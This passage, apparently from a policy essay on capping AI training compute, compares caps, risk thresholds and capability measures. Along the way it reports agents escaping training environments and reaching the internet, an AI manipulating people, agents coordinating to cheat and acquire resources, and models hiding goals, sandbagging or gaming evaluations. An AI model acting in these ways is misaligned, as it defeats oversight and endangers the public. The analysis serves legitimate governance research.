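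This is a decent reply, but the bound is less reliable than it looks. Kokotajlo warns in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that some failures become visible only when it is too late, because a smart model with bad goals might hide its goals and behave well until it no longer has to. A year without a disaster is weak evidence against that. New tools can also make an old model more dangerous than it was during its trial year.

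The reply also makes the danger-threshold cap look much like a freeze with a margin. As long as nobody knows F_D, supporters of either policy would pick an existing model and keep capability at or below its level. They would respond differently to new evidence, since only someone who wants to avoid the danger would raise the cap if the danger turned out to be far off, or lower it if the danger turned out to be close.

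That makes it important to keep learning. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to a proposal that AI companies publish their research, expresses this hope in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". This approach works for dangers that appear gradually and in public, but it is less reassuring when dangers appear suddenly or models hide what they can do.

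### Plan A and a higher threshold

The most detailed alternative to MIRI's approach would let training compute grow. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan begins with a temporary worldwide pause on new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. After that, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, AI improves under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.

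In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops at what Kokotajlo calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which does what top human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. The plan is to use billions of copies of it to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and to continue the pause for as long as that takes.

This ceiling is far above MIRI's. The plan argues that the world can live with AI at this level because it would run in guarded data centers, watched by people and by AI from rival companies. Alexander says the same precautions would not contain a superintelligence. The danger threshold, F_D, therefore depends partly on safeguards. A model that would be unacceptable on the open internet might be acceptable in a sealed building, and F_D rises as the building's safeguards improve.

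The plan restrains algorithmic progress to make growth in compute safe. Companies publish their research, and the participating countries decide which new methods are too dangerous to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, quotes the plan's figures for the world's total stock of AI compute. The stock grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040.

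How much that growth matters depends on how well the restraint works. Suppose the largest training run grows as fast as the total stock does in the early 2030s and starts at a hundredth of the ceiling. If methods don't improve (G = 1), the run reaches the ceiling after 2.9 years. With G = 3 it takes 1.7 years, and with G = 10 it takes 1.2. MIRI's low cap and Plan A's rising cap both stay below F_D / (m × G^t). Plan A can let compute rise only because it assumes a higher F_D and a G close to 1.

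The authors also see risks in staying low. In Alexander's account, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, as arms control treaties often have. The plan also assumes that about 1.5% of existing chips stay hidden, and a secret project using them might reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) in somewhat more than a decade. If methods and chips keep improving, a university department's hardware may eventually be enough for dangerous training, and then no government could verify compliance. On this view, a very low cap uses up the limited time before one of these things happens.

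Forethought objects that the growing stock of compute would make a collapse of the deal much worse. By the plan's estimate, ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The stock grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so an explosion would be about 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. At the 2040 speed, an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in a day. The plan addresses this risk by having each country keep its data centers where its rival can destroy them, but Forethought doubts that a government would really destroy most of the modern economy.

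Forethought leans toward the reverse order, starting with a ban on new chips and factories while allowing slow progress through better methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks a similar version could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Its cap could not rise, and would have to fall once the permitted models reached the capability ceiling.

Forethought's worry applies at least partly to MIRI's proposal too. A limit on the size of each training run doesn't reduce the number of chips that a government could switch to one enormous run after leaving the agreement. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's own authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

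### Limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These danger thresholds could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

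If safeguards raised the permitted level of effective compute by a factor of S each year, the cap would be

F(t) = (F_D / m) × (S / G)^t

The compute limit would fall while training methods improved faster than safety did, and rise if safety got ahead. MIRI would also let the limit rise once somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely, but until then it wants no superintelligence. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, ask how capable superintelligence should be allowed to become.

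Nobody can calculate a cap from OpenAI's proposal yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

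The essay does, however, include one condition that people could test, which is that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. By that standard, the limit might already be close. In *An Alien Mind*, a September commentary on an essay by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the lack of monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model alarming. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models that same month, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

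### How near the threshold is

In November 2025 MIRI believed that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation-state. In May, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and getting onto the internet. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, as did a similar incident at Anthropic in which the AI manipulated people. Over the summer, groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

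These authors have warned about AI for many years and chose events that support their warning, but the events are well documented. The events suggest that AI has already passed a threshold defined by hacking ability. They also show that models can act together against their developers' wishes, so a loss of control looks closer than it did in 2025.

The most useful outside judgment comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. So MIRI's 2025 judgment may still have held in the summer of 2026, for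 takeover if not for hacking. But if limited capability is the main thing keeping the risk low, further gains will erode that protection, which is the strongest argument for a cap.

Automated AI research is probably the threshold to watch. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei thinks AI could be nearing the point where models build more powerful versions of themselves without people. Mowshowitz paraphrases Pachocki as saying that internal results lead him to expect such self-improvement within a few years. Amodei and Pachocki both run projects that would benefit from people believing this, but both also gave it as a reason to slow down.

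We can roughly estimate F_D from a forecast like Kokotajlo's, which puts the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. That date is two years away, and F\* is about 10^26. If developers kept their best runs at that size and only improved their methods, reaching the threshold by then would imply that F_D is 10^26 × G^2 with the methods of late 2026. That is 9 × 10^26 at G = 3 and 10^28 at G = 10. If they also made their runs five times larger each year, the figures would be 25 times higher, at about 2 × 10^28 and 2.5 × 10^29.

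The illustrative 10^27 is therefore near the bottom of the range, but not unreasonable. A median forecast also leaves a 50% chance that the threshold comes sooner, which would make F_D lower. But many forecasters expect full automation later than Kokotajlo does, and Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates run from 2028 to 2033.

Someone whose danger threshold is nation-state hacking can set the cap by reference to an existing model, Mythos, rather than a forecast. Later models have presumably overtaken Mythos, so matching it with the best current methods should take less than 10^26 FLOP. With a tenfold safety margin, the cap would have to start below 10^25 FLOP, at least ten times lower than the cap for a freeze at today's frontier.

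## The case for holding risk constant

An agreement would limit AI capability only because a capable model might cause harm. That harm also depends on who has the model, how well they control it and how well others can defend themselves, all of which can change while the model's capability stays the same. An agreement could therefore hold the level of risk constant and let the permitted capability rise or fall as these factors change.

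Regulators of other dangerous industries often set limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between unacceptable and broadly acceptable, regulators in many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

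A limit on risk lets AI developers choose how to meet it. They could train a weaker model, or train a stronger one and guard it better.

Negotiators can't simply copy the numbers from other industries, though. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 5% chance of one in a given year exposes each person to 500 times the risk that the British regulator calls unacceptable. The Dutch nuclear rule is even stricter on large accidents. It accepts a probability of only 10^-5 / N^2 a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. For eight billion people that is about 10^-23, and nobody could ever show that an AI system meets such a standard. The accepted probability also varies by industry and country, ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

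### Risk thresholds compared with the alternatives

Capability is a closer proxy for harm than compute, but it is harder to measure. A risk threshold limits what people care about, but Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise in its *Issue Brief*.

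Other experts have similar reservations. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated statements in late 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.22 for letting risk thresholds inform decisions about releasing a model, but exactly 0 for a strict rule that a model over the threshold may not be released. Respondents agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). A compute cap roughly amounts to using training compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable, and respondents agreed that nobody should do this (1.20).

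Supporters of quantified thresholds hope to improve the methods. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for testable thresholds based on measurable probabilities, but acknowledges that there are no widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus even on which current methods are best. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail and estimate the chance of each, but they can't do this for a general-purpose AI that people use in all sorts of settings.

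In practice, AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 0% on whether it states the risk the company accepts as a probability and a severity.

A falling cap suits the indirect approach of Koessler and colleagues fairly well. A technical body could estimate the risk and set the cap accordingly, while inspectors would only have to count operations. No developer would need to prove that its training run was safe. But the technical body would have to use capability as a rough proxy for risk, and compute as a rough proxy for capability.

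### Three meanings of constant risk

"Constant risk" can mean the probability that a permitted run crosses the danger threshold, the expected harm per year, or the total risk over the life of the agreement.

The probability of crossing the threshold is the simplest to connect to a compute cap. A run at the cap has an effective compute of F(t) × G^t, and it crosses the threshold if this is at least F_D. If p is the accepted risk level, the cap has to satisfy

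Pr( F(t) × G^t ≥ F_D ) ≤ p

at every time t. There is a probability here because F_D and G are both uncertain. A cap based on a best guess of F_D needs a safety margin that somebody has to choose, whereas in this condition p and the uncertainty determine the margin.

This probability mostly reflects uncertainty about where the threshold is, not a new risk taken with every run. Suppose G is known exactly and the cap falls at that rate. The largest permitted run then has the same effective compute every year, so it is either above the threshold from the first day or never above it. A hundred such runs are hardly riskier than one, and a 5% risk stays at 5% however long the agreement lasts. But uncertainty about G adds risk over time, because errors in the estimate compound.

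Expected harm per year depends on how many people obtain a dangerous model and what they do with it, which the condition leaves out. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm for each kind of misuse by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm done by a success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly separates how often catastrophes occur from how much is lost in each.

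Negotiators can use expected harm to compare threats as different as cyberattacks and pandemics. But a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected harm as the certain death of 80 million, and many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse.

Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at any point during the agreement. If each year brings an independent chance r, the total after T years is

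1 − (1 − r)^T

so a yearly risk of 5% adds up to 23% after five years and 64% after twenty. To keep the total at 5%, the yearly risk can be about 1% in a five-year agreement but only 0.26% in a twenty-year one. An agreement with no end date can't accept any constant yearly risk at all, because the total eventually approaches certainty. The yearly risk would have to keep falling.

If a treaty only required countries to keep risk below 5%, they could therefore interpret it very differently. They would also have to agree on the period over which to count harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that counting harm within 12 months might suit AI companies' planning, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop.

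### Why constant capability does not mean constant risk

Expected harm can still grow under a cap that holds capability constant, because the same capability keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance. The performance effect is that an actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford to train one, and someone who still had $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

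Without a cap, the two effects partly offset each other. The companies that spend the most will usually discover a dangerous capability first. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) describes a "critical period" before groups with less money can reproduce the capability. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model finds. By the time the other groups catch up, the leaders should have even better models to defend with.

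A cap that holds frontier capability constant cancels the performance effect for the leaders but leaves the access effect for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues discuss tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the best models were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, they stop pulling ahead and the others catch up. A compute cap would create a ceiling by law. The leaders could still run more copies of their models than anyone else, which might remain a substantial advantage in defense.

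Catching up could be quick. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars in 2025, and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If G is 3, the cost of matching that run's capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year, to $240,000 after one year and $14,000 after three. All these runs would be legal under a cap that started at 10^24 and fell at the rate G. Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause, the access effect would let more and more actors develop dangerous models, and that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute might not fully prevent this.

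The access effect matters less if a developer has already published a model with the capability. Anyone with enough chips to run the model can then use it, so cheaper training gives few additional actors access. The access effect matters most for capabilities that the leading companies have kept to themselves.

Risk can also fall while capability stays the same. Companies can use existing models to find and fix vulnerabilities. DNA synthesis firms can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can control laboratory equipment. Better security can stop people from stealing models, and alignment research can make models less likely to act against their developers' wishes. How much defenses can achieve depends on the threat. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

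Heim and Koessler conclude that better methods set only the "upper limit" on how fast a threshold may need to fall to track a given level of risk. They think it might need to fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. They are right if changes other than better methods reduce risk on balance. But if the number of dangerous actors grows faster than defenses improve, the cap has to fall faster than G.

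### A simple model

A rough version of the calculation by Anterola and colleagues shows how access and defenses could change the cap. It counts catastrophes instead of measuring harm:

yearly risk = N × c × s

Here N is the number of actors with the most capable permitted models, c is the yearly chance that a given actor sets off a potential catastrophe, either deliberately or by losing control of a model, and s is the share of potential catastrophes that defenses fail to stop. The formula is a reasonable approximation when the result is small and the actors are independent.

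Deriving a cap from a level of risk also requires an assumption about how c depends on capability. Suppose c is proportional to effective compute, so that a permitted AI model with a fifth of the effective compute makes each actor a fifth as dangerous. The table projects three years ahead from a cap of 10^26 FLOP, with G set at 3. All the numbers are made up.

| | At the start | Access grows faster | Defenses improve faster |
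|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors (N) | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Yearly chance per actor (c) at the original capability | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share not stopped (s) | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Yearly risk at the original capability | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Effective compute that keeps risk at 0.5%, relative to the start | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Cap in FLOP | 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

A cap that held capability constant would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. When access grows faster, that cap is five times too high to hold risk constant, even though defenses have improved. The cap has to fall by a factor of about 5.1 a year instead of 3, so the best permitted model gets worse.

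When defenses improve faster, the permitted capability can rise, but the cap still falls by a factor of about 1.75 a year. To keep the cap at 10^26 FLOP for all three years, N × s would have to shrink by a factor of 27, or 1,000 if G were 10. Better defenses are therefore more likely to slow the cap's fall than to reverse it, unless research on new methods also slows sharply.

Alignment research would enter the model through c. If it halved the danger at every level of capability, the permitted effective compute could double. For an AI that nobody can control, s might be close to 1 whatever the defenders do, and then a lower c has to offset any growth in the number of actors.

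The result depends heavily on the assumption that c is proportional to effective compute. If c rose with the square of effective compute, a fivefold change in risk would require only a 2.2-fold change in the permitted capability. If c jumped from near zero to a high value at some threshold, the permitted capability should hardly change. The table also overstates how much a lower cap helps, because people with smaller budgets already have somewhat weaker models and count toward N once the cap falls to their level.

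### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Nobody knows the real values of N, c and s. Koessler and colleagues explain that there is little data from past incidents, and that people are bad at estimating rare, very harmful events and can't estimate the ones they haven't thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and about weaknesses in a country's defenses.

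Even cybercrime, which has a long record, is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. The success rates and numbers of attacks in their model are their own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to support any number.

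In the simple model, a tenfold error in the risk estimate causes a tenfold error in the cap, equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress at G = 3.

However, a government that sets a cap accepts some level of risk even if it refuses to estimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies, whose decisions already involve unstated judgments about acceptable risk. If the government states the level it accepts as a number, other people can at least dispute it.

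It may also be easier to estimate how much risk has changed than how high it is. To hold risk at its starting level, officials need to know whether N has doubled, but not whether it rose from 10 to 20 or from 50 to 100. Training costs provide some evidence about the number of actors, and staged attacks provide some about defenses. Holding risk constant seems to be the most practical form of the goal, but the starting level could be far too high, and officials could not tell that from ratios alone.

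### A reason to loosen the cap

People who want a higher cap could produce a risk estimate low enough to justify it. Koessler and colleagues expect that a risk limit set in advance would stop companies from deciding afterward that a risk was acceptable, but would give them more reason to report a low estimate. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues worried even more that companies may downplay risks (an average score of 1.44) than that reliable methods are lacking. A government whose companies want to train bigger models would also be tempted to report a low estimate.

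Companies could also loosen the rule through the choice of baseline. For threats that exist without AI, it makes sense to count only the risk that a new model adds. But a company could then argue that its model adds little because its competitors are about to release something just as dangerous. If every company argued this way, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, and asking each to estimate a single step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. This makes it harder for assessors to steer the total risk estimate toward a particular figure, though someone still has to choose the assessors. Because a cap that is too high could allow permanent harm, an agreement should require much stronger evidence for raising the permitted capability than for lowering it. Freezing capability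 has the advantage over a risk target of avoiding most of the argument over risk estimates, but the risk under a freeze may gradually rise.

### When the limit should end

If a cap is meant to control risk, the agreement should relax it once the risk has fallen far enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what conditions could trigger this. But a cap that stays at the same level allows more capable models as training methods improve, even if none of those conditions has been met.

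Past treaties are not much help. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke reviews specifies an achievement that would end it. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, starting with the most important:

- whether a condition tracks the real risk even when companies or governments try to manipulate it
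- whether it leaves countries enough control over their own affairs
- whether everyone can verify that it has been met
- whether earlier treaties have used something like it successfully

Progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's defenses, tracks risk best. In the simple model, it corresponds to lowering c and s. But it is harder to verify than a date and has little precedent in earlier treaties. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge it, but expects some governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty. A fixed end date is easy to verify and common in treaties, but it is unrelated to risk.

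Finke also considers relaxing the limit after a period without AI incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose, and a good safety record under the limit is weak evidence that development would be safe without it. Finke rates this condition as medium for how well it tracks risk, which seems too high.

The recommended agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken.

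Leaving the conditions until later is sensible because nobody can write good ones yet, but the deadline is more dangerous. If a cap started at 10^26 FLOP, fell at G = 3 and ended after five years, a developer who went back to runs of 10^26 would get an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^28, or 243 times what the agreement had allowed the day before. This jump would happen only because the negotiators had failed to agree. To hold risk constant, an agreement should continue by default until its members have settled on a condition and met it, although fewer countries might be willing to sign one like that.

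## Which measure of capability the cap should hold fixed

Officials need to measure capability to set a cap, even though inspectors can enforce it by counting operations. They need to know how much compute a given capability takes, whichever of the three goals they choose. Even G depends on the measure, because someone has to decide what counts as the same capability.

Officials could use a model's pre-training loss, its combined score on many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks it can complete. Of the three, loss is the most closely related to compute but the least related to what people worry about.

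### Pre-training loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pre-training it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

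In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the first three values below. The last column converts each loss L into e^(-L), the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Loss | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
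|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known | 50–51% |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, a measure of prediction should track general progress better than a test of any one skill. Such a measure also suits a compute cap, because scaling laws relate loss to compute. Officials could estimate how much compute this year's best methods need to reach a loss of 0.76 and set the cap there.

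Pachocki would limit loss directly, setting the same limits for all developers and letting them pass a limit only after reaching a safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current alignment tests to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

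*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply, summarizes four difficulties that the essay names. Companies are hard to compare, perplexity numbers aren't tied to evaluations that anyone can act on, they leave out progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

Comparisons are hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model seems to have reached Pachocki's window for transformative capabilities,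 although it predicts no better than the first.

Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this example, and defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for tokens isn't hard. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. But comparisons over time need care even within one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that its published curve may not correct for this.

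Loss has a floor above zero because no one can perfectly predict what a writer will write, and nobody knows where that floor is. For OpenAI's code, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 eliminates 23% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. An agreement that let loss fall by a fixed amount each year could therefore permit much bigger improvements than it seemed to. Larsen and colleagues aren't very concerned about this, or about loss being detached from evaluations, because both problems affect when to slow down and they want to slow down now.

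Progress after pre-training is a much bigger problem. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers.

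A compute cap that counts every stage of training is better than a loss limit here, but it would still be too high if officials used loss to decide how fast to lower it. Better RL methods get more capability from the same number of operations, and the pre-trained model's loss doesn't reflect this.

A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that a more confident model needs a large enough gain in accuracy to achieve a lower loss. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gets nine right and is 99.9% confident every time has an average loss of 0.69, almost all of it from its one mistake. A model that gets eight right and is 80% confident every time has an average loss of 0.50.

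Developers could also raise a model's loss on purpose to stay within a limit. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler versions might require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming the limit. For instance, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its loss hard to compare with an ordinary model's.

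Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI. Their other main worry is overhang, meaning better methods that companies discover but can't yet use. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could quickly jump to near where it would have been without a limit. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on methods. A falling compute cap creates the same overhang, whatever measure officials use to set it.

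### Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Most benchmarks are informative for only a short time, because models fail almost every task at first and solve almost every task a few years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by comparing models tested on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

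score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the published results, without using release dates or compute. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that scores 39% on WeirdML has an index value of about 140, and one that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has about 150. Officials can therefore compare the two models even if neither was tested on the other's benchmark. In practice, a model needs at least four informative scores, and its index value comes with an interval that reflects how consistent those scores are.

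The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It says outright that the assumption is false and adopts it for simplicity. The assumption still works better than one might expect, because a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found that their rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.73.

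Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. These exceptions matter for safety because a company could train a model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else, and its index value might be no higher than the reference model's. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity value also draws on tests that the general index leaves out. An agreement meant to limit hacking ability should use the cybersecurity index.

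Developers usually game benchmarks to make a model look better than it is, for example by training for particular tests or reporting only their best results. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, and it runs its own tests and collects independent results to limit this. Under a cap, a company that wanted a loose freeze would want the reference model to score high, because this raises the permitted level. But it would then want models trained with less compute to score low, because G would seem smaller and the cap would fall more slowly. Evaluators have much less practice at detecting deliberate underperformance.

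Negotiators could also use an index value as a trigger, for example by agreeing that stricter rules apply once any model reaches 205, which is 31 points above Fable 5.2's record. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete. If that still held, a model at 205 could complete tasks more than 70 times longer than Fable 5.2 can.

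A trigger that high needs harder tests. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 174 and as steep as ARC-AGI, models at 205 and 215 would both score above 99.8%, too close to tell apart. But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. Epoch AI also says that index values may shift as it adds data, even for models whose results haven't changed, and that it may revisit the two fixed points. An agreement should name a reference model and a version of the index, so that a statistical update doesn't change what is legal.

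### Task time horizons

Most people find a task's length easier to understand than an index value. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The length is the time a human expert needs to do the task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Models sometimes get a good score without doing the task, so METR also searches the runs for cheating,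 and reviewers check the suspected cases by hand.

METR's older tasks became unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A treaty shouldn't treat a measured time horizon as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from 12 to 62. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Errors in the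 human times are much less of a problem for a freeze, because officials can give the reference model and the new model the same tasks, so the errors affect both.

Horizons also leave out most kinds of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Models did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a long horizon on checkable tasks doesn't show that a model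 can automate all of that research.

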